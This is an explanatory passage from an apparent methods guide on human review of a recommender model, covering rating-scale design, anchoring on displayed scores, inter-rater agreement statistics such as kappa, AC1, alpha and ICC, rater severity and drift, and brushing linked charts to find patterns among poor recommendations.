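| Ratings | Agreement on five levels | Agreement after merging into two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evidence | 48.6% | 71.6% |
| Intuition | 51.0% | 71.5% |
| Five random raters | 45.7% | 70.2% |

Merging the levels raises agreement among the random raters by more than 24 percentage points, so the real raters' rise from 49 to 72 per cent is about what merging alone would produce. The comparison is approximate, because real raters favour some levels over others and 300 of the passages had ten ratings instead of five. On another of the study's measures, where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single person's five-level rating was only 0.14 for evidence and 0.16 for intuition. The higher agreement after merging is not evidence that merging solved this problem.

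Results are mixed on measures such as kappa, which correct for chance agreement. In *TADDLE* (2026), which presents a tool to detect poor AI-written peer reviews, two annotators rated 90 reviews on a five-point scale. Their kappa was 0.64 when the ratings were merged into two levels. On all five levels it was 0.56 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large disagreements. These figures are not directly comparable, but they show no clear gain from merging.

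The same ratings also show that merging levels can hide how close the annotators were. They were within one point of each other on 87 of the 90 reviews and never more than two points apart. After the researchers merged levels 1 to 3 and levels 4 and 5, the annotators disagreed on 14 reviews. At least 11 of those disagreements must have been a 3 against a 4, a one-point difference that merging turned into a pass against a fail.

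*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides better evidence for merging rating levels. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.68 on two levels, compared with 0.45 or 0.54 on five (the paper reports both figures for five levels). Merging can therefore improve agreement by more than chance would, at least in some tasks.

In all three studies, however, people used a five-level scale and the researchers merged the levels afterwards. Husain and Shankar's main argument is that people think more carefully when they have to choose between pass and fail. The studies cannot show whether this is true, because none of them compared a group giving stars with a group giving pass or fail. The argument rests on experience, and it is a reasonable basis for a small review programme. The invented company could use pass/fail for suitability and add a three-level severity question for errors. The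 developers would then have a clear verdict on every item and know how severe each error is.

### Corrections and opinions of the model

If the reviewer names the dataset that an analyst should have received, the developer can look up its score and find out why the model ranked it lower. However, corrections take the reviewer more effort, and people who spend their time repairing errors might come to underrate the model.

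In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied this in three experiments. The participants were crowd workers and students, not domain experts reviewing a model in their own field.

In Experiment 1, 107 crowd workers reviewed what they believed were the results of a face-detection system. They saw three rounds of 30 images, with boxes around the faces the system had supposedly found. The researchers had prepared the results by hand so that exactly 80 per cent were correct in every round. The experiment varied both the type of feedback and what participants believed would happen to it. Some participants only answered whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Some were told that their feedback would go to researchers for quality control, and others that the system would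 learn from it between rounds. To make this convincing, the second group had to wait 45 seconds while the system supposedly updated itself, although it never changed.

According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback on a task with objectively correct answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The introduction makes the same claims about participants who redrew boxes in Experiment 1. The experiment's own statistics do not support them:

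- After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. The difference between the two types of feedback was not significant, although it was borderline, with a reported p-value of 0.050.
- Trust, which the researchers measured with three statements at the end, did not differ significantly either.
- The only significant difference by type of feedback was in how participants thought the system had changed. Those who redrew boxes had a more negative view of the change than those who answered yes or no.

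Whether participants believed that the system was learning from them made no significant difference to any of these measures.

The stronger claims match an experiment that the same team published in 2020, which did find lower trust and perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues reused data from that study for two of the four groups in Experiment 1 and recruited new participants only for the other two, so Experiment 1 is not an independent repetition. Because every group gave feedback, the experiment can compare redrawing boxes with answering yes or no, but it cannot show the general effect of giving feedback.

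Experiments 2 and 3 did include a group who were told they were only checking quality for human researchers. Participants read 45 textbook passages in three rounds. A simple classifier labelled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its choice. A second group could correct the label and rate the relevance of the words, and a third could also replace the words with their own. The classifier's accuracy was again 80 per cent in every round. Experiment 2 used 144 crowd workers and a fixed order of passages. Experiment 3 used 94 computing students and varied the order, in case it had affected Experiment 2's result.

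| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 students |
| Task | Faces in images | Subjects of texts | Subjects of texts |
| Perceived accuracy, by type of feedback | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |
| Trust, by type of feedback | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Not significant (p = 0.226) |
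| Perceived accuracy between first and last rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference between images and texts comes from how subjective the feedback is. A missed face is plainly an error, and correcting one after another may make errors more memorable. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The researchers point out that participants also received an explanation of each decision in the text task but not in the image task. The tasks also differed in length and subject.

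The results give the invented company little reason to avoid asking reviewers for corrections, but a better reason not to ask them whether the model seems to be improving. In all three experiments the system's accuracy stayed constant, yet on average people thought it had got worse when the items were images and better when they were texts. The developers should calculate any change from verdicts on individual items.

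### Rating before seeing the score

RekomGNN displays the model's probability in the same row as the stars. This is convenient for an engineer who wants to know why an item scored badly, but reviewers who see the probability may shift their ratings towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reported that users of a recommender system tended to rate items towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. The same users rated fairly consistently across different rating scales, which suggests that hiding the prediction may matter more than choosing the right number of stars. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) explains that the distorted ratings go back into the system as data and make its estimates of what people like inaccurate.

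Jesse Bockstedt explains in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* that people who saw a specific number were more biased than people who saw a graphic, and that the bias was stronger when they gave their own rating on the same kind of display. A tool that prints a predicted star rating as a number and then asks for stars has both problems. RekomGNN shows a probability and collects stars, so it avoids only the second problem.

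*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect among people doing specialised work. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of 560 final estimates, the participant's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so if the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the final estimate was typically about 4.4 points higher. The AI's advice influenced participants whether it improved their estimates or made them worse, and its influence appeared to be stronger under time pressure.

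An effect of that size would seriously mislead a developer. Suppose reviewers in the invented company gave their own opinion and the displayed score those same weights. Suppose also that the model's scores were useless, with no relation to the reviewers' opinions, and that scores and opinions varied equally. The final ratings would still have a correlation of about 0.6 with the scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The developers would think the model was fairly good, when the correlation came from showing reviewers its scores.

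The reviewer should therefore give her verdict before she sees the score, and the software should save it. The software should also mix the 100 shown items with the 100 withheld ones in random order, because if she knows which items the analysts received, she can guess that those scored above the cut-off. Once she sees the score, she may notice something she had overlooked and change her verdict. The software should then keep both verdicts, so that the developers can use the first to measure the model's accuracy and the second to look for faults.

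Corrections need the same protection. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of the wrong labels uncorrected, and offering payments to the top performers made no meaningful difference. Fewer than half of the annotators answered the survey about their attitudes, so the link with attitudes is based only on that minority. It is still safer for the reviewer to name a better dataset from her own knowledge than to start from the model's suggestions. Husain and Shankar similarly advise reviewing the first cases without an AI agent's help, because its guesses can bias the reviewer and lead her to miss other faults.

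Delaying the score has a drawback in a tool like RekomGNN, which uses the probability to sample items and link its charts. Maya could not carry out her investigations without the probability, but she could rate a batch of items in a plain list before opening the charts.

### A model review form

This form puts the questions in that order. The third column shows how the reviewer in the invented company might have judged one of the archive datasets. She can leave the note and the correction blank if a dataset is suitable, and she rates the harm only if the system made an error. In the earlier example, she would rate the harm for 30 of the 200 items.

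| Question | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the score appears** | | |
| Should the system recommend this dataset to this analyst? | Yes or no | No |
| How sure are you? | Sure, unsure, or ask a colleague | Sure |
| What is the problem? | One or two sentences, without looking for the cause | "These figures stop in 2014." |
| Do you know of a better dataset? | Name, or blank | Current regional sales |
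| **After the score appears** | | |
| Was the system's decision right? (The software fills this in.) | Correct, wrongly shown, or wrongly withheld | Wrongly shown; score 0.83 |
| Is the score out of line with those of similar datasets? | Comment, or blank | Blank |
| How much harm could the error do? | Little, wasted time, or a bad decision | A bad decision |
| **At the end of the batch** | | |
| Is anything wrong with the recommendations as a group? | Comment, or blank | "Too many come from one archive." |

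## Checking that the ratings can be relied on

A completed form records one person's judgment on one day. Before a developer spends a week looking for a fault, the company should check whether another expert would give the same ratings and whether the lead reviewer would give them again a month later.

Suppose a second expert in the invented company fills in the form for the same 100 shown recommendations, without seeing the lead reviewer's answers. The lead reviewer called 20 of them poor. The second expert calls 25 poor, including 15 of those 20.

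| | Second expert: poor | Second expert: suitable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Lead reviewer: poor** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Lead reviewer: suitable** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. Here it is 85 per cent, because the reviewers agreed that 15 of the 100 items were poor and 70 were suitable. This figure is easy to understand but overstates how reliable the ratings are, because two people who usually answer "suitable" will often agree even if neither has looked at the datasets.

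Cohen's kappa allows for this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept her own proportions of "poor" and "suitable" ratings but assigned them at random. In the example, both reviewers would call an item poor 5 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.25) and suitable 60 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.75), so p_e is 65 per cent.

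κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The two experts achieved 57 per cent of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends on how often people agree and on how their answers split between the categories. The two annotators in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* agreed on 84 per cent of their two-way judgements, slightly less than the experts here, yet their kappa was 0.68. Those figures imply chance agreement of 50 per cent, which is typical when the answers split about evenly. This makes kappas from two projects hard to compare unless faults are about equally common in both.

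### When faults are rare

Now suppose the model is better, and each expert calls only 6 of the 100 items poor. They agree on 2 poor items and 90 suitable ones, so raw agreement rises to 92 per cent. But chance agreement rises to 89 per cent (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94), and kappa falls to 0.29.

The agreement expected by chance is now so high that only 11 percentage points remain above it, so a few items can change kappa a lot. Kappa would have been 0.47 if the experts had both rated the same three items poor instead of two, and 0.11 if they had shared only one. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this problem the "kappa paradox" and describes it in a study where two annotators rated extracts of legal reasoning.

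In the extreme case, one reviewer gives the same answer every time. If the second expert passed all 100 items and the lead reviewer failed six, they would agree on 94 per cent, chance agreement would also be 94 per cent, and kappa would be 0. This happened to some annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI.

Many researchers respond by adding Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the reviewers called poor. This estimate is at most 50 per cent and shrinks as one answer comes to dominate. With π at 6 per cent, chance agreement is 11 per cent, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or 0.91.

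| | 20 and 25 poor, 15 shared | 6 and 6 poor, 2 shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| AC1 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| AC1 if both had answered at random in the same proportions | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Share of the lead reviewer's poor items that the second expert also called poor | 75% | 33% |

Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026), in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, argue that AC1 "better reflects true agreement" when nearly every item gets the same score. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often two reviewers will give the same answer, but a poor guide to whether they recognise the same faults. Two experts who each flagged six items at random would get an AC1 of 0.87, hardly less than the 0.91 of the experts who read the items. A reviewer who passes everything may also have a high AC1 with her colleague, but her answers contain no evidence that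 she can spot a fault.

The same caution applies to real data. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, asked paid graders with degrees in the relevant subjects whether a document fully answered a search query. Only 11.8 per cent of the answers were yes. A multi-rater version of kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, but graders who said yes at random 11.8 per cent of the time would have had an AC1 of about 0.74.

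The last row of the table, along with the counts behind it, is probably the most useful to a company that wants to find faults. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected measures for a similar reason, to show whether judges really are inconsistent or only appear so because of the formula. The company could also give the two experts a test set with more faults, which would make kappa steadier, although the raw agreement on that set would not apply to ordinary recommendations.

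### Stars, several reviewers and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between four and five stars the same as one between one and five. *Weighted kappa* takes into account how far apart the ratings are. With linear weights, a gap of two stars counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

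The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Suppose two reviewers rate 20 datasets, and each gives every number of stars four times. They agree exactly on 10 datasets and differ on the other 10:

| Size of the 10 disagreements | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One star each | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Two stars each | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

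Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements alike, however far apart the ratings are. Quadratic weights count larger gaps more heavily, but they give little weight to small disagreements, even frequent ones. If the system recommends everything with four or more stars, a consistent difference between 3 and 4 affects what users see. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses quadratic weights for ordered scales and unweighted kappa for yes/no questions and unordered categories. It also compares a language model's ratings of chatbot conversations with reference labels. On the four ordered scales, the model matched the exact level 38 to 58 per cent of the time and was within one level 85 to 93 per cent of the time. A developer can learn more from both figures than from a single coefficient.

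Kappa in its usual form also needs two reviewers who judged the same items. In practice, a colleague from personnel may rate 30 datasets, someone from the warehouse another 40, and the lead reviewer all of them. *Krippendorff's alpha* can handle any number of reviewers and gaps in the ratings. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between pairs of ratings and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, so the same formula works for pass/fail, stars or percentages. For the 100 pass/fail verdicts in the first example, alpha is 0.57, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

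The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) treats ratings as numbers and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between the items rather than from the people rating them. It has several versions, and a published ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the one they used. If the second expert always gave one star fewer than the lead reviewer, the ICC for consistency would be 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement would be lower. A company that applies the same cut-off to every reviewer's star ratings needs the absolute agreement version.

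| Ratings to compare | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, pass/fail or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two reviewers, stars or severity levels | Weighted kappa, with the share of ratings within one level |
| Several reviewers, or reviewers who each judged only some items | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical ratings that the company intends to average | ICC |
| One answer dominates | Raw agreement, kappa and the number of shared faults, with AC1 as a supplement |

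### What averaging gains

An ICC can describe a single rating or the average of several. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.57, so that 57 per cent of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between datasets and 43 per cent is noise. Averaging three independent ratings leaves the real differences alone and cuts the noise to a third, about 14. The reliability of the average is then 57 / (57 + 14), or 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses this for *k* ratings with a single-rating reliability *r*:

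R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Ratings per item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reliability of the average | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The second rating brings the largest gain, and the step from five ratings to ten costs as much as the first five together.

Schmidt and colleagues had almost exactly these numbers. Their 46 graders scored documents from 0 to 4, with a minimum of three graders per document and an average of 3.1. Alpha for one person's grade was 0.571, which they note is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable. The ICC for the panel averages was 0.802. They therefore based their analysis on the averages. The panel ICC comes from the same grades by arithmetic equivalent to the formula, so the match between them is not separate evidence that averaging works.

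Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If all three reviewers saw the model's score before rating and it biased them in the same direction, their average would be just as biased as a single rating. Language models used as judges can also be consistently biased. *Reliability without Validity* found that some gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, but strongly favoured an answer because of its position.

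Collecting three ratings per item also means reviewing fewer items for the same effort. The company could use 600 judgements to rate 200 recommendations three times each or 600 recommendations once each. With a reliability of 0.57, the second plan would estimate the overall error rate with a margin of error about a third smaller, provided the company divided the items among several reviewers so that no one person's strictness decided the result. Repeated ratings are worthwhile when the result for an individual item matters, such as when it will become a label in the training data. Testing whether one model beats another can require even more ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per item from each model and from the human evaluators were too few.

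### Strict and lenient reviewers

Some reviewers rate more harshly than others. If the lead reviewer rated one version of the model and the second expert rated the next, the share of recommendations rated poor could rise from 20 to 25 per cent even if the new version was no worse.

If one rater is stricter than the other, most of their disagreements should go in the same direction. In the first example, the second expert was stricter on 10 of the 15 disputed items and the lead reviewer on 5. A split at least that uneven would occur about 30 per cent of the time if neither were stricter overall, so the company has little reason to think the second expert is. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. Two people coded whether a chatbot had advised a user to seek professional help or to stop using the chatbot, and the second person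 applied the definition more strictly in every disagreement.

With several reviewers, statisticians can estimate severity and item quality together. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to five-point ratings of summaries:

log [P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a reviewer gives the rating *c* + 1 instead of *c*. The odds rise with the item's quality (θ) and fall with the reviewer's severity (ρ), the difficulty of scoring well on the question (δ) and the difficulty of the step from *c* to *c* + 1 (τ). On this scale, a dataset with a 70 per cent chance of passing with one reviewer would have a 46 per cent chance with a reviewer one unit stricter. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish,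 2026) uses this family of models to adjust human labels for differences between reviewers.

The method works only if reviewers judge some of the same items. If the lead reviewer rates only sales data and a colleague rates only personnel data, nobody can tell whether the colleague is strict or the personnel recommendations are bad. The model may also fit badly, for instance if a reviewer is harsh about old files and generous about everything else. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the items, the reviewers or the concept being measured, rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

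A reviewer who seems severe may have read the instructions differently, and a team of two or three can often resolve this by talking. In the study by Young and colleagues, two people scored how easy it was to start using each of 89 mapping models. Most of their disagreement was over models that came with installation files and a demonstration notebook, which one person consistently rated level 3 and the other sometimes rated level 2. They clarified the boundary between the two levels before the full scoring began and needed no statistical correction.

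### Asking the same reviewer again

People also rate the same item differently at different times. Recommender researchers call this *natural noise*, and a model can't learn to predict a rating that the person wouldn't give again. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) proposed asking users to rate some items again and using both answers to clean the data before training. This made the recommendations considerably more accurate. Since users are unlikely to rate a whole catalogue twice, they also studied how much it helps to have only some of the items rated again.

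Experts can also be inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, from a recent paper in the researcher's own field, appeared both times without warning. The ICC between the two scores was 0.586. A single researcher's score had to change by more than 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently attribute the difference to a change of mind rather than noise. Ratings of particular qualities were no more consistent, with quadratic-weighted kappa ranging from 0.28 for the idea's clarity to 0.63 for its acceptability.

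The paper's evidence is stronger for noise than for the drift mentioned in its title. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, while individual researchers' scores moved up and down by much more.

A company should measure how consistent its lead reviewer is before comparing her with her colleagues. If she repeats only 85 per cent of her own verdicts, then 85 per cent agreement with a second expert does not show that the two have different standards. The company can check by slipping 20 recommendations she has already rated into her next batch. If 17 of the 20 verdicts match, her true consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 95 per cent. That range is too wide to report, but 20 repeats are enough to reveal a serious problem.

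### Standards that change with the work

Criteria drift can move many verdicts in the same direction, whereas noise moves them in both. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of criteria drift. It is a study of nine people from industry who built automatic checks for a language model. In most sessions, the model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they couldn't say what their criteria were until they had graded some.

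The participants' criteria changed in two ways. They wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad answer, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any answer containing a name that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. High self-agreement can also hide a change of mind, because one participant twice failed an answer that seemed acceptable just to be consistent with earlier grades.

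The study was small, and the developers who took part had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have led to fixed criteria, because the criteria depended on the answers being graded, and new answers keep arriving. Practice does not guarantee better judgement either. Over the first two rounds, the chatbot evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

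Standards can also shift over months. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so the arrival of harsher voters cannot fully explain the increase.

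The visitors wrote their own questions, and the records do not include the text. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the questions' language, length and difficulty as far as they could, but people may still have asked harder questions in ways the records do not show. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that chose a winner, so a general decline in the voters' care is unlikely. People became harder to satisfy but did not change their minds about which answer was better. This is a reason to have reviewers judge two versions side by side when the versions are several months apart.

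The direction of a shift is hard to predict. Arena's voters became stricter, while the two developers with the proper-noun rule became more lenient. Statistical corrections for severity may miss both shifts. The models they use usually assume that a reviewer's severity does not depend on the order in which she sees the items, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), which proposes a more flexible model.

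A fixed set of reference items is a simpler safeguard. Chen and colleagues used votes on other pairs of unchanged models to estimate each month's shift, then subtracted it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The invented company could include the same 20 recommendations in every batch, half of them poor, and check whether the lead reviewer's verdicts on them change. It would need to keep a copy of each original dataset and a note of what the analyst was working on. Otherwise the reviewer may rightly reject in September a sales table that was current in March, and the company would mistake that accurate verdict for a stricter standard.

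When a criterion changes, someone has to go back to the earlier items it affects. To find them, the lead reviewer can compare the items she passed with those she failed and look for near-identical datasets that received opposite ratings. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) similarly builds a scoring tool by deriving the rules from examples, based on what items with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

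### Mistakes and real differences of opinion

Some disagreements between raters are worth keeping, although an agreement statistic counts every one as a failure. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, two participants both had a criterion against hashtags in the answers. When a tweet mentioned a company only in a hashtag, one participant wanted the model to leave the name out, while the other wanted the name without the hash sign. More careful grading would not have resolved the disagreement, because they wanted different outputs.

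The written notes are the best way to tell such cases from mistakes. After both experts have saved their verdicts, each can read the other's note and say whether she would change her own. Suppose this happens with the 15 disputed recommendations in the invented company:

- On six, one expert had overlooked something, such as a missing month of sales, and changes her verdict.
- On five, the dataset is useful but the analyst has no permission to open it, and the form does not explain whether that counts as poor.
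- On four, both experts understand the dataset and the question, and neither changes her mind. One thinks a sales analyst should see old figures for comparison, and the other thinks they clutter the list.

The six mistakes only need correcting. There may be a few more among the items the experts agreed on, since both experts can miss the same gap. Checking whether each verdict matches its notes is worthwhile, because some evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* gave good scores but wrote negative comments.

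The permission question needs a rule, which the lead reviewer can write. She should then apply it to all 100 items, including those on which she and her colleague agreed, because they may have agreed for the wrong reason. A better definition can make an unreliable question usable. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, four psychology students marked whether a chatbot had told a distressed user to leave the conversation and seek professional help, and alpha was only 0.17. The researchers split the question in two, asking whether the chatbot recommended professional help and whether it advised the user to limit or stop contact with chatbots. They went through the marked replies again, and two coders compared their answers on a fifth of them. Kappa was 0.68 for the first question and 0.90 for the second. Because the people and the set of replies were different, these figures don't show exactly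 how much the split improved agreement, but the original wording had plainly combined two questions. Three of the team's other ratings, including one for emotional support, were also too unreliable to use.

For the four remaining disputes, the company should keep both experts' verdicts, because the developers need to know that the experts disagreed. An average of "half suitable" would describe neither expert's view. The company should also ask the analysts whether they want old figures. If some do and others don't, no single label for the dataset will be correct, and the developers will have to give the model information about the analyst's task. If they need a label in the meantime, the lead reviewer can choose one and mark it as provisional.

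Averaging is suitable when several reviewers with similar knowledge estimate the same quantity and their differences follow no consistent pattern. The three-level question about harm may be one such case. The company should still look at the spread of ratings before using the average, because the average can be a rating that no reviewer gave. For example, two ratings of "little harm" and two of "a bad decision" average to "wasted time".

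Whichever method the company uses, it should calculate agreement from the verdicts the experts gave before they talked. If they talk until everyone agrees, kappa is always 1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* uses the verdicts from before discussion, although its annotators later settled their differences.

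## From single poor ratings to a pattern: triage by brushing

The invented company's lead reviewer has now rated 100 shown recommendations, 20 of them as poor. A single fault often spoils many results, so it is quicker for a developer to look first for what the 20 have in common than to investigate them one by one. Brushing is one way to do that.

### What a brush computes

*Brushing Scatterplots* (Becker and Cleveland, 1987) describes brushing on a screen of scatter plots, one for each pair of variables in a dataset. The analyst uses a mouse to move a rectangle, the brush, over one of the plots. The brush can highlight, label or delete the points inside it, and it does the same at once to the points for those cases in all the other plots. Earlier programs, such as PRIM-9 in the 1970s, already let people select part of a plot, and Becker and Cleveland turned the idea into a set of methods.

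A brush divides the cases into those selected and the rest, and each linked chart shows how another property varies among the selected cases. To learn anything, the reviewer has to compare them with the rest. When the lead reviewer selects the 20 poor recommendations, a bar chart of source systems shows that 14 came from the old archive. The archive supplied only 25 of the 100 recommendations, so it is overrepresented among the poor ones. If it had supplied 70, a count of 14 would be unremarkable.

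| Source | Poor | Suitable | Total | Share that is poor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old archive | 14 | 11 | 25 | 56% |
| All other sources | 6 | 69 | 75 | 8% |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

The reviewer can brush the poor items, which raises the archive's share from 25 to 70 per cent, or brush the archive, which raises the share of poor items from 20 to 56 per cent. Both shares rise by a factor of 2.8, and the two factors are always equal. Brushing the archive is more useful because it also selects the 11 archive datasets that were suitable.

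If an item's source were unrelated to its quality, the chance of finding 14 or more of the poor items in the archive would be about two in a million. But the sample has only 25 archive items, so the true share of poor items in the archive could plausibly be between 37 and 73 per cent.

In RekomGNN, a brush filters the linked charts, so the unselected items disappear and the reviewer has to remember what the full chart looked like. The table doesn't change, because Brumar and colleagues found changing rows disorienting. They describe brushes over probabilities and features but not over star ratings, so an engineer who wanted to chart all the one-star items would probably have to export the table first.

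### Maya's two investigations

The engineer Maya uses brushing in both of Brumar and colleagues' scenarios. The first starts from the analyst's own workbook, which she gave one star. Like all of that analyst's workbooks, it scored no more than 0.4, below her cut-off of 0.5, and she does not yet know why.

Maya then brushes the histogram of workbook probabilities, which highlights the workbooks in the scatter plot so she can compare their features. The features hardly differ between workbooks, which would give the model little basis for ranking one above another. She makes a note to revisit feature generation and pre-processing, though she has not yet shown that either is at fault.

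All the workbooks scored low, so Maya has no high-scoring ones to compare them with. She gets a better comparison from a second user, whose probabilities are more spread out, and the model seems to have too little information about the first user. She could test her idea about features by checking whether the features vary more among the workbooks of users who get good recommendations.

In the second scenario, Maya looks for patterns in what the model scores highly. Starting from one user, she brushes the histogram of other users to select those with high probabilities, and tries different features on the scatter plot's horizontal axis. For this user and several others she checks, probability rises with centrality, the measure of a node's prominence in the graph. Brumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works, because its results agree with a simple ranking by popularity.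 It could also be a warning, since a model that mostly repeats the popularity ranking would add little to a list of the most-opened workbooks.

Next she examines curated data sources, whose probabilities form a bell shape around 0.5 for most users. She brushes the low end and then the high end. The low-scoring sources come mainly from certain communities (clusters of closely connected nodes), and the high-scoring ones mainly from others. This comparison is stronger than the one in the first scenario because both selections contain the same type of content.

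At the end of the investigation, she gives one star to each of the five lowest-scoring databases, none of which has a path to the user. She compares them only with the five highest-scoring ones, and ten databases from the two extremes are not enough to show how closely a missing path correlates with a low score. Brushing over all the databases would give her a better idea.

Maya ends both investigations with ideas to test. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning. Most of the papers aimed to concretely improve a model or its data, but more often than not the researchers did not measure the improvement directly. Subramonyam and Hullman also warn that it may be impossible to verify a user's explanation of a model's performance without collecting more data.

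### Patterns that appear by chance

A reviewer who brushes enough charts will find some patterns that are due to chance. Suppose the company records 20 features of each dataset, such as its size and number of columns, and divides each feature into five ranges of 20 items. That makes 100 possible selections. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five of them would look significant even if none of the features was related to quality.

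These false patterns can look convincing. With 20 poor items among the 100, each range contains four poor items on average. By chance alone, about six of the 100 selections would contain seven or more, and about two would contain eight or more, which is at least twice the average.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured it by giving people artificial data with known patterns. More than 60 per cent of the insights participants reported were false. According to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021), the participants were 28 moderately experienced analysts who were asked for any reliable observations.

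People do better with a narrower task. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Battle and Heer in which participants answered specific questions, such as which part of an aircraft was damaged most often, and got at most 25 per cent wrong. The two figures measure different things, but people are plausibly more careful when they choose from a few possible answers than when they report whatever catches their eye. A reviewer who asks "Are the archive's datasets worse than the others?" is therefore less likely to be wrong than one who asks "What looks odd here?"

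The way a chart displays the data also affects how many false positives people make. Sarma and colleagues showed 180 people sales figures from 20 of the 200 stores in each region and asked which regions were profitable on average. Each screen had 12, 16 or 20 charts. Participants gained 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for doing so wrongly, so they had reason to be cautious. Those who saw only the individual data points made more false positives than they would have by running a separate statistical test on each chart with no correction for the number of charts. Those who saw the average with an interval or a probability curve made fewer. Even in those groups, more than a quarter of the regions that people called profitable were not.

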